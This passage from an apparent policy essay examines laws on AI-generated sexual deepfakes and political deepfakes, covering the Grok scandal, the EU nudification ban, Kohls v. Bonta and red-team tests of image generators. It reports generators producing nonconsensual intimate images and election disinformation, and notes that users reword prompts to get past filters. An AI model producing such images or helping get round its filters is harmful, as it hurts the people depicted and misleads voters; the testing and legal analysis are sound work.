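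Like the January rule, the August policy has no exception for consent, so adults may not sexualise their own photographs either. xAI does consider consent when it removes images. *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), which xAI published in May, lets people report non-consensual intimate images of an identifiable person, and xAI promises to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The difference makes sense because xAI has only the user's word about consent before Grok makes a picture, while a complaint from the person shown is direct evidence that they object.

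As with complaints to OpenAI, the victim has to find the image before reporting it. Other people can see a picture made in Grok's app or on its website only if they have its link, so a victim may hear from classmates that a picture exists and still be unable to report it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In June 2026 WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, including some that users had made without the subject's consent, according to a passage quoted by Social Media Today. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI later removed the links. The links show that xAI was hosting such pictures five months after it announced its limits, and that it removed these ones only after a journalist enquired. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate,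 because they aren't a random sample of what people make with Grok.

Canada's commissioner concluded in findings published the same month that both companies had broken the law by failing to obtain consent and by offering a service that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The commissioner recommended that they suspend Grok's image model until they could show that its safeguards worked. The companies rejected the findings and kept the model running, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform. Those reports could include the failure rates that xAI has never published. The commissioner could not fine the companies, and has called for the power to impose penalties and issue binding orders.

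Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, which can impose fines, opened a case against X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limited its power over standalone chatbots. Ofcom can therefore investigate the pictures that spread on X, but not those that xAI's own app makes for a user in private, although by January the app was already less restricted than Grok on X.

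On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties concerning illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and set aside the child-protection duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found gaps in the age checks that keep children from pornography on X, but that X had closed them and they were not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom has made no finding on the illegal content duties. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to restrict access to the site.

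The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle argued that the existing law should have prevented the scandal. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". In Vergnolle's view, X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools, will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

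Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. Such blocks stop legitimate uses as well as the abuse, and Indonesia has since lifted its own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law, and told the company to "take immediate action". The Reuters reporters had deliberately not asked for nudity or explicit sex acts, which laws such as the federal Take It Down Act may cover. Many of the pictures that people found degrading may not be illegal under those laws.

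Victims have also sued. PBS covered a suit by the influencer Ashley St. Clair over Grok's images. Vergnolle cites a complaint claiming that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and separate accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. xAI could defend itself more easily against the first claim if it persuaded a court that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. That argument wouldn't help against the second, because users didn't choose the training data.

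## The EU ban on nudification systems and other legal duties to refuse

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Small websites had sold such pictures for years, but Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Grok probably drew the most public attention to them.

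Regulators in Canada and Britain had to judge Grok under general laws on personal data and online platforms. The EU ban applies to the image system itself, so it comes closer than those laws to specifying which requests a model must refuse. Rules in the United States, Britain and Denmark have different targets and mostly don't specify what a model must refuse.

### What the EU bans, and for whom

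The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids outright. The first covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. The second prohibition has an exception for conduct that national law treats as legitimate, such as police work and red-teaming.

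The AI Act separates the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. A provider may not offer a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The ban covers a system with another purpose only if the prohibited material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

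A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An architect who draws houses with a generator that has weak safeguards does not break it, and neither does someone who generates a nude picture by accident.

Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in *AI Act*, Parliament's press release on the June vote. That description is fair for an app whose purpose is undressing people without their consent, but whether the ban applies to a general image generator depends on how good its safeguards are.

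Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that private individuals now also break the law if they use AI to make intimate images of others without consent. This is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses AI at home to undress an ex-partner in a photograph would therefore be more likely to face liability under national criminal law than under the AI Act.

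The preamble to the amending law limits "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture in which these are covered falls outside the ban unless it shows a sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not have applied to them. It would have applied to the full nudity that AI Forensics found in Grok's app. A provider that wants to prevent what happened on X in January needs a stricter rule than the EU's, and xAI's August 2026 policy is stricter on this point.

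Realism depends on whether the person's face, voice or body is credible, regardless of the setting. A believable nude of a president standing on the moon would count as realistic, but a cartoon nude would not. Edits to an existing intimate picture fall outside the ban if they don't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity, so a photographer can still brighten a nude portrait or replace its background.

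### Consent in the law and consent in the product

The depicted person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover the particular picture or edit. Someone who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to appear in a generated sex scene. General permission to use a person's face, like that given by Sora users when they enrolled, would not be specific enough either.

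For a system intended to make intimate images, the preamble expects the provider to build in a way to reliably collect the depicted person's consent and prove it later. The user's attestation would hardly be enough, so a provider would probably need verified consent, like Sora's face scan, and a record of what the person agreed to. An adult performer could then lawfully license their own likeness.

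The provider of a general-purpose generator doesn't need to check consent, because it can refuse every realistic intimate image of an identifiable person. The legal limit depends on consent, but most providers will enforce this simpler rule about content. It prevents adults from making such pictures of themselves, though that loss is small compared with the harm of wrongly assuming consent.

Deciding who is identifiable is harder. The ban doesn't cover nudes of people who don't exist, but as with X's January rule, the system has to distinguish these fictional people from real ones. Without an uploaded photograph, the provider has to rely on names and face matching, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. Many providers will avoid the problem by blocking all photorealistic nudity.

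### A filter that misses some requests

Suppose a company plans to release a general image model that edits uploaded photographs. Its testers send 1,000 requests to undress people who have all agreed to the test, and the model returns a prohibited kind of picture for 20 of the requests. The subjects' consent matters because the preamble mentions red-teaming as legitimate only in connection with child sexual abuse material.

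Undressing people isn't the model's purpose, so the company has to ask whether such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Since Grok has already produced them, they are clearly foreseeable in an editor that accepts photographs and can draw nudity. Whether they are reproducible is less clear. They plainly are if one request works every time. If the 20 failures came from requests that the system usually refuses, the company could argue that no user can count on getting the picture. A regulator could answer that 100,000 similar requests would still yield about 2,000 pictures. The regulation doesn't define "reproducible" or give a rate.

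If the outcome is reproducible, whether the provider complies depends on its safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images. The preamble lists examples, including cleaned training data, refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse, but having all of them doesn't guarantee compliance.

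The company therefore needs test records and needs to know how its competitors perform. If similar products miss 1 request in 1,000 using methods the company could adopt, a miss rate of 20 in 1,000 will be hard to defend. If every product misses about 20, the company has a good argument that it meets the state of the art, but it must still show that the reduction is sufficient. The standard also rises over time, so a filter that passes in 2026 may be inadequate a year later.

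The binding article is worded more strictly than the preamble, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited images. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. The preamble's version is still the more plausible reading, because no filter stops every prohibited request. If "reliably" meant "always", the EU would have banned every capable image editor.

The company is also not excused if a user gets around its filter by rewording a request. It has to plan for foreseeable workarounds, unless they require the user to modify the system significantly. Köver notes that users can get past the prompt blocks at OpenAI and Google.

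The duty continues after release. If a user reports that a certain kind of request always gets past the filter, the company must fix the problem. If it ignores the report, it could break the ban even though its filter was adequate at launch. The regulation sets no deadline for the fix.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they could read a final version. The final version won't settle what the ban requires either, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Until a regulator or a court rules on a real case, the company in the example can't know whether 20 misses in 1,000 are too many.

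### Who enforces the ban

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office has sole responsibility when one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also covers AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. The AI Office should therefore be responsible for both the @Grok account and xAI's separate app, whereas Ofcom could investigate only the pictures on X.

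Other providers answer to their national regulator. In Germany that is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy. Köver says the agency received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A group with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million, while a start-up with €2 million could owe at most €140,000. The lower limit protects honest small firms, but a small nudification business might treat such a fine as a cost of doing business.

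Such businesses often operate from outside the EU, so the European Commission is also putting pressure on the companies that lead users to them. According to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they stop these apps from spreading. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

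The ban is harder to apply to models that people download. Köver explains that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system. Alexandersson says the same of a developer who builds an add-on for undressing people, but thinks it is unclear whether the ban covers distributing the model's parameters alone.

### The United States: publication and removal

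The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images online, whether real or generated. A generated image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. For a generated image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication harmed the person or that the publisher intended it to, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Different rules apply to images of minors.

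The criminal part took effect at once. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which is probably why xAI promised that month to remove images within 48 hours.

None of this obliges a generator to refuse anything. A user who digitally undresses a colleague in a photograph and keeps the image has not published it. The @Grok account is a harder case because it posted its own output. But the crime requires someone to publish knowingly, and it would be hard to show that anyone at xAI knew about a particular image.

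Removal also depends on someone finding the image. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They counted 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. This broad count includes eight members, all women, who appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 who appeared on pages that paired their name or portrait with links to AI generation tools. Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, where a platform's duty to remove images does little good.

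### Britain: the person who makes the image

In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of an adult who has not consented, unless the creator reasonably believed they had. Requesting such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it. Both offences are in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and have applied since February 2026. Neither requires anyone to share the image, so they cover an ex-partner who makes one at home, whom the EU ban probably misses. They also cover more kinds of image than the EU ban, since an image of someone wearing only underwear can count as intimate.

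The request offence fits what happened on X, where users asked @Grok for pictures in public threads. But it applies to the user, who may have committed an offence even if the chatbot refuses. If the chatbot complies, the offence doesn't by itself make the provider criminally liable.

In December 2025 the British government separately announced a ban on creating or supplying nudification tools, which it took forward in its Crime and Policing Bill. The announced ban was aimed at tools designed for this purpose, so it seems unlikely to cover a general image editor with an imperfect filter. The ban may not apply as soon as Parliament passes it, because British offences often start only when ministers make regulations. The creation offence took almost eight months to come into force. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted British rules require platforms to remove generated intimate images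 within 48 hours, as American ones do.

### Denmark: a right over realistic imitations

Denmark's government took a broader approach in the draft law it published in July 2025. It would amend the Copyright Act so that people could object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death and would not be limited to sexual images. It would therefore cover the fake arrest photograph of the president, and a cruel but fully clothed edit of the colleague's holiday photograph if somebody posted it.

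The draft makes exceptions for satire, parody and similar forms of comment, but not when an imitation amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The government planned for the right to apply from 31 March 2026. This doesn't show that it took effect, so the draft is better evidence of how the right was designed than of Danes' current rights.

Like America's NO FAKES bill, the Danish approach applies when an imitation is made public. A provider that only gives a picture to the user therefore has little to decide under it, but one whose system posts pictures itself, as @Grok did, would have to judge before posting whether the person consented and whether the picture is parody.

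| | What it targets | What it asks of a general image model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Offering or using a system that makes nonconsensual intimate images | An effective filter and prompt repairs; proof of consent if the system is meant for intimate images | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing such images; platforms that don't remove them | Nothing before the image exists | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
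| UK offences | Creating or requesting such images | Nothing directly; the separate tool ban concerns purpose-built systems | Creation and request offences since February 2026 |
| Danish draft | Publishing realistic imitations of any kind | A judgment about consent and parody, if the system itself publishes | Planned start was 31 March 2026 |

### Objections about speech

The EU ban has no exception for satire. In July 2025 the television series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic AI-made video of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert, with genitals that had eyes and talked. The ban's preamble excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body", which may cover the talking genitals. The rest of the body looked real enough to worry a cautious lawyer, though a drawn version of the same joke would be safe.

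EU lawmakers argued in the preamble that the ban is a justified limit on free expression because it is narrow. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, applies only where AI increases the nudity or explicitness, and allows anything the person consented to. This argument is persuasive for almost all satire, since a politician's critics rarely need a believable nude to make their point. An exception for the rare case in which they do would have done little harm, although abusers would certainly have claimed their pictures were jokes.

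The more practical worry is that providers will block lawful images, because missing a prohibited one risks a large fine while refusing a lawful one may only annoy a customer. Lawmakers respond that providers of general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. They also list uses that remain lawful, such as virtual fitting rooms that keep intimate parts covered, and medical simulations made with the patient's consent. Doctors may make such images without consent when a patient is unable to give it, for example in an emergency. But no company has to offer these uses, so a swimwear shop or an anatomy teacher may still find that every mainstream generator refuses their requests.

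AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned that holding open-source developers liable for every misuse by others would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the biggest companies. Köver writes that the final rules take account of this by making whoever modifies the model responsible. Under the preamble, regulators should also consider how a developer released a system when judging what repairs are reasonable.

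In the United States the objections concern the removal duty in the Take It Down Act. Someone who wants a lawful picture taken down can send a request, and the platform has 48 hours to check it. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object and no specific penalty for false requests, and it protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal duty on these grounds. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and supported making publication a crime. The sponsors replied that the law covers a narrow class of images and that requests need a signed statement made in good faith. The signed statement may deter careless requests but not dishonest ones.

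The British offences raise the separate question of whether the state should punish someone for a picture that nobody else sees. The government at first proposed to require proof of a motive, such as causing distress or obtaining sexual gratification. Critics in the House of Lords argued that making the image without consent is itself the violation, and Parliament dropped the motive requirement but kept a defence of reasonable excuse. The critics were right that motives are hard to prove, and the creator's claim that the image was a joke between friends does not help the person depicted.

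Denmark's proposed rule would allow parody, which makes it the hardest for a model to apply. A realistic video of a prime minister announcing a ridiculous tax could be clear satire to people who follow its maker but mislead people who see it after it has been forwarded. A model asked to generate the video can't tell who will see it.

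## The Kamala Harris parody video: satire in realistic form

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted an imitation campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president. The narration, in an AI-made copy of Harris's voice, called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet" who might not know the first thing about running the country. Kohls put "PARODY" in the title, but Elon Musk reposted the video on X with an approving comment that did not mention parody.

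The EU ban on sexual images restricts little satire, but a rule on political images could restrict a great deal of it, since mocking politicians is one of the main reasons people make them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that the video should be illegal. On 17 September 2024 he signed two election laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839, and announced that he had made it illegal. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

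### Two laws and two rulings

AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" with malice in the 120 days before a California election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The term covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It included fake scenes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or electoral chances. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages, even if the person they sued had only republished it. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a notice, in a prescribed size, that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody.

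AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to respond to a user's report within 36 hours and to remove or label the material if it met a similar definition. This law did exempt satire and parody, but the platform had to decide what qualified.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, one of them the satire site The Babylon Bee. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he held that this one did not.

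One fault was that the law punished only deception that hurt a candidate. It would have allowed a fake clip of Harris rescuing a drowning child but not one of her pushing the child in. American courts treat this as viewpoint discrimination, which is very hard to justify. The law also went well beyond defamation law by letting almost anyone sue over harm that had not yet happened.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters. It could let only harmed candidates sue. It could also rely on fact-checking and public education, which he thought the state had not seriously tried.

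California argued that satirists only had to add a disclaimer. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that requiring one "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size requirement, but he rejected the offer because the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on serious forgeries.

He also found the law too vague, because the same video can help a candidate with one voter and hurt them with another. California's lawyers illustrated the problem when, at a later hearing, they would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. Early in the case they had argued that a voter could have mistaken the video for a real one, and the governor had presented his new laws as the answer to it.

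AB 2655 failed for a different reason. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) says that on 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled for X and the video platform Rumble under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 protects.

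The state appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The central question is whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers of their users' posts, though some of the plaintiffs also want the court to strike it down on free-speech grounds. Their supporters include the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). The briefs concern only AB 2655, so California seems to have accepted its defeat on AB 2839.

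Election deepfake laws in other states have also been challenged in court. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new law. Manney (2026), in the conservative opinion column *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, attributes the ruling to viewpoint discrimination, the same fault Mendez found in California's law. Kohls is also challenging a law in Minnesota. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns went into the midterms with no federal rules on AI and no agreement among the states.

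None of these rulings requires a company to generate anything. The First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI is probably free to set its own limits, as UNC Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) points out. A provider can refuse to make a video that California cannot ban. It still has to distinguish jokes from forgeries, and courts have worked on that problem for much longer than AI companies have.

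### The test from *Hustler v. Falwell*

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. In small print at the bottom, the magazine told readers not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

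The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Falwell's award in 1988. It held that a public figure cannot win damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court rejected the standard Falwell's lawyers had proposed, outrageousness, because jurors would end up punishing whatever they found distasteful. An AI filter that blocks "disrespectful" pictures of politicians has the same weakness.

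The case therefore depends on whether a reasonable viewer would think the work states actual facts about the person. Falwell's case was easy because the story was preposterous and appeared in a magazine that readers knew for crude jokes.

The script of the Harris video is preposterous too, since no candidate calls herself a puppet in her own advertisement. But the rest of the video resembles a real campaign advertisement and uses a convincing copy of Harris's voice, so viewers have to recognise the joke from the words alone. People who follow American politics would do so almost at once, but someone who hears ten seconds of it while scrolling might not. Mendez noted that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for authentic recordings. A few mistaken viewers don't defeat a parody, because the test is based on a reasonable viewer rather than the most gullible one, but they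 make the result harder to predict.

A cartoon avoids this difficulty because viewers know from the start that it isn't a recording. If a cartoon Harris announced a plausible and unpopular tax rise, few people would take the scene for news footage, but many would believe a realistic version. In realistic form, the test protects broad jokes much better than subtle ones, even though the subtle ones are often better satire.

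### The caption and the file

A court applying the test can examine the title, the account that posted the work, and how people reacted, but a generator has only the request and the file it produces. The user writes the caption afterwards, and people who share the file may remove it.

Kohls and Musk posted the same Harris video, but only Kohls's post included the title that made it plainly a parody. Viewers of Musk's post could recognize the parody only from the absurdity of the script. Kohls had labelled his work, as a responsible satirist should. So had Eliot Higgins, whose pictures of Trump's arrest also spread without their label.

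Asking users whether they intend a parody would help as little as asking them whether a colleague has consented to an edit. Even a truthful answer describes only the user's own post.

A generator can judge how realistic the output is and how believable the script would be to someone who saw no caption. If it assumes the caption will disappear, it will refuse some satire that a court would protect. I think that assumption is right for realistic video, because captions are easily lost, but wrong for cartoons, which still look like cartoons when reposted without a caption.

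No rule for generators would prevent every deception of this kind. In August 2024 the Harris campaign's account posted a five-second clip in which JD Vance, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, seemed to concede that his party was sometimes anti-union. X Corp. notes that the clip ended just before he said "but not me and not Donald Trump". The footage was real, so an AI label would have been wrong and a ban on fake scenes would not have applied.

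### The 2026 midterm campaign

On 11 March 2026, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) describes an AI-made Talarico narrating his past tweets for nearly a minute and a half. PolitiFact confirmed that Talarico had written the posts and that the footage of him reading them was fake.

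Republicans responded that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words". That defence applies to the posts, but a CNN story carried by KEYT reports that the fake Talarico also made comments on them that the advertisement appears to have invented. Viewers could not tell by listening which words were invented. The video doesn't work as a joke in the way Kohls's did, because it is more effective the more real it looks.

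IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* reports that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared on screen in the video, though critics called them easy to miss. Even if the label had been prominent, viewers would have learned from it how the party made the video, but not which sentences Talarico had written.

In June a group aligned with Trump released an advertisement that showed Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "Favorite Things" about transgender children, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). It was probably more insulting than the March video but less deceptive, since hardly anyone would think the performance was real. It is much closer to protected parody under the Falwell test. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, similarly judged one absurd Talarico advertisement unlikely to fool most voters and the March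 one far more dangerous.

Texas passed a criminal law against political deepfakes in 2019, but it applies only in the 30 days before an election and only to state races, so it doesn't cover US Senate races. A proposal to require disclosure in paid political content made with AI failed in the Texas legislature.

Axios reported in June that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI voluntarily, and that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they retook Congress in November. While disclosure is optional, voters can infer little from a missing label about whether a video is real.

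### Free speech and election integrity

*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) sets out the free-speech case against AB 2655. The two groups argue that a state must show a real problem before it restricts political speech, and that nobody has shown deepfakes having a meaningful effect on an American election. They say candidates can answer false videos, and that 120 days is plenty of time to do so. They add that the law would have covered much speech unrelated to elections, such as a neighbour's post about a candidate's disputed property line.

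They also argue that the law would suppress true statements, citing the Talarico advertisement as a video that repeated a candidate's own words. The advertisement is a poor example because it included invented commentary. Their general point is still good, since an honest dramatisation of something a politician wrote would have met the law's definition of deception.

Their evidence on elections is weaker than they suggest. Most of the research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, before AI advertisements became common, and the effect of any single video on an election is hard to detect. This uncertainty is a fair objection to a state banning speech, but it doesn't show that the videos do no harm. A school board candidate is also much less likely than a senator to be heard in reply.

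The election-integrity argument is about how deepfakes affect voters. Robert Weissman, quoted in Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, argues that voters have no realistic way to tell that they are watching a fake, and calls the label on the March video "all but invisible". California's expert witness told the court that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter and can confuse people into not voting. Sandra Cai, whose company sells deepfake detection, wrote in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that a video has already left its impression by the time viewers begin to doubt it. Mendez accepted that the danger was real, but a privacy group that supported California conceded that AB 2839 covered more than existing laws against impersonation.

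The two sides disagree most about who should bear the burden while the evidence is uncertain. In court the state bears it, and I think the free-speech groups are right about that. A company's refusal is a smaller restriction than a law, because a satirist can still hire an impressionist or use another tool without risking a lawsuit. Providers therefore have some room to act on a plausible risk, but less than they might like, since nobody can appeal a filter's decision to a judge and several large companies could easily adopt the same cautious rule.

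### One request under four rules

Suppose Kohls asked a video generator to make his entire advertisement, with a photorealistic Harris speaking in a copy of her voice. A provider would handle the request differently under each of the four rules available to it.

Under a rule that allows caricature but not photorealism, the generator would offer a drawn Harris. It would also have to change the voice, because the voice made the original convincing. An exaggerated voice is harder to define than a cartoon face. Most of the jokes would still work, but the video would no longer closely resemble a real campaign advertisement, which was part of what Kohls was mocking. The drawing and the altered voice would show that the video was a joke even if someone rewrote the caption.

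A rule requiring a visible label would let Kohls have the realistic version with a notice inside the picture. Reposting would not remove the notice, though cropping or covering the picture might. Viewers could also miss a small notice, as critics said of the Talarico video, while a large one spoils the comedy. "AI-generated" leaves open whether Harris said these things somewhere else, whereas "not a real recording" is true of everything a generator makes, so the generator can use it without deciding what is funny. For the Harris video, the generator should also add a spoken notice, because the deception was mainly in the sound, which anybody could play without the picture.

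A provider could instead block only specific falsehoods, such as wrong voting information, invented arrests and fake endorsements. Kohls's request involves none of these, so the generator would make the video in full, with no label. This rule is the easiest to explain and test, and it follows Mendez's suggestion about lies on voting procedure. But somebody has to write the list in advance, and it would not include the invented remarks in the Talarico advertisement or the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears.

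If the provider left the matter to defamation law, it would make the video and let Harris sue. A claim against Kohls would almost certainly fail because of the title and the script. Musk's post, which left out the title, was more likely to mislead people, but Section 230 protects users as well as companies when they share someone else's content, so Harris would probably lose that case too. Courts would rarely decide such a case before the election.

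The rules differ more on other requests.

| Request | Caricature only | Visible label | Specific falsehoods | Defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic video of a candidate reading real posts and adding invented remarks | Offer a drawn version | Make it with a label | Make it | Make it; the candidate could sue over damaging false claims |
| Realistic photograph of a president under arrest | Offer a cartoon | Make it with a label | Refuse | Make it; the president could sue |
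| Cartoon of a real election official giving the wrong voting date | Make it | Make it with a label | Refuse | Make it; the voters it misled would have no claim |

A rule that restricts only realistic depictions would wrongly allow a cartoon of an official giving the wrong voting date. The wrong date misleads voters just as well in a cartoon as in a photograph, so a provider should block false voting information in every style.

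I would have providers combine these rules by letting people caricature politicians freely, blocking false voting information, and allowing photorealistic satire only if the file itself carries a label and the script would be hard to believe even without it. Kohls's advertisement would probably pass, but the Talarico monologue would fail even with a much larger label, because its invented remarks were written to sound like something he would say.

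## Outside tests with invented news and election scenes

Since early 2024, groups independent of the AI companies have tested image generators by requesting pictures of events that never happened, such as a candidate in a jail cell or an official tearing up ballots. The generators often produced the picture in more than 40% of cases, while OpenAI's own tests of its image generators found missed violations in roughly 1% of prompts. Both figures can be right because the testers chose different requests, counted different things as failures and allowed themselves different numbers of attempts.

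### The 2024 election tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* describes sending 40 prompts about the 2024 American election to each of four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced election disinformation, which included images that could support false claims about candidates or fraud, in 41% of the 160 runs. Midjourney did so in 65% of its 40 runs, so the other three together did so in about a third of theirs.

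The researchers asked image tools for pictures of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed, Donald Trump in a jail cell, and boxes of ballots in a dumpster. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report (2024), the tools were particularly prone to making false scenes about voting, but only some did badly on candidates. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator both ran on DALL·E 3, whose safeguards looked for famous names and faces. A picture of ballots in a dumpster has neither. Every provider except DreamStudio's had a specific policy on election disinformation, so many of these images broke the companies' own rules.

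Midjourney promised to block pictures of Biden and Trump before the election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reports that Midjourney still made misleading images of them in 50% of tests. In August NewsGuard (2024) gave the same 20 prompts to three systems and got false or misleading images for 16 from Grok, 9 from Midjourney and 2 from DALL·E. By then Midjourney blocked every request for Biden or Trump, but it could still illustrate other false news. NewsGuard called Grok "at least 35 percent more likely" than the others to produce such images, but 35 is the gap in percentage points between Grok and Midjourney. Grok was nearly 80% more likely than Midjourney to produce them.

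AlgorithmWatch ran its own test before the European elections that June. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers were not following safety measures they had recently announced. OpenAI, for example, had said in January that DALL·E would decline requests for real people, including candidates.

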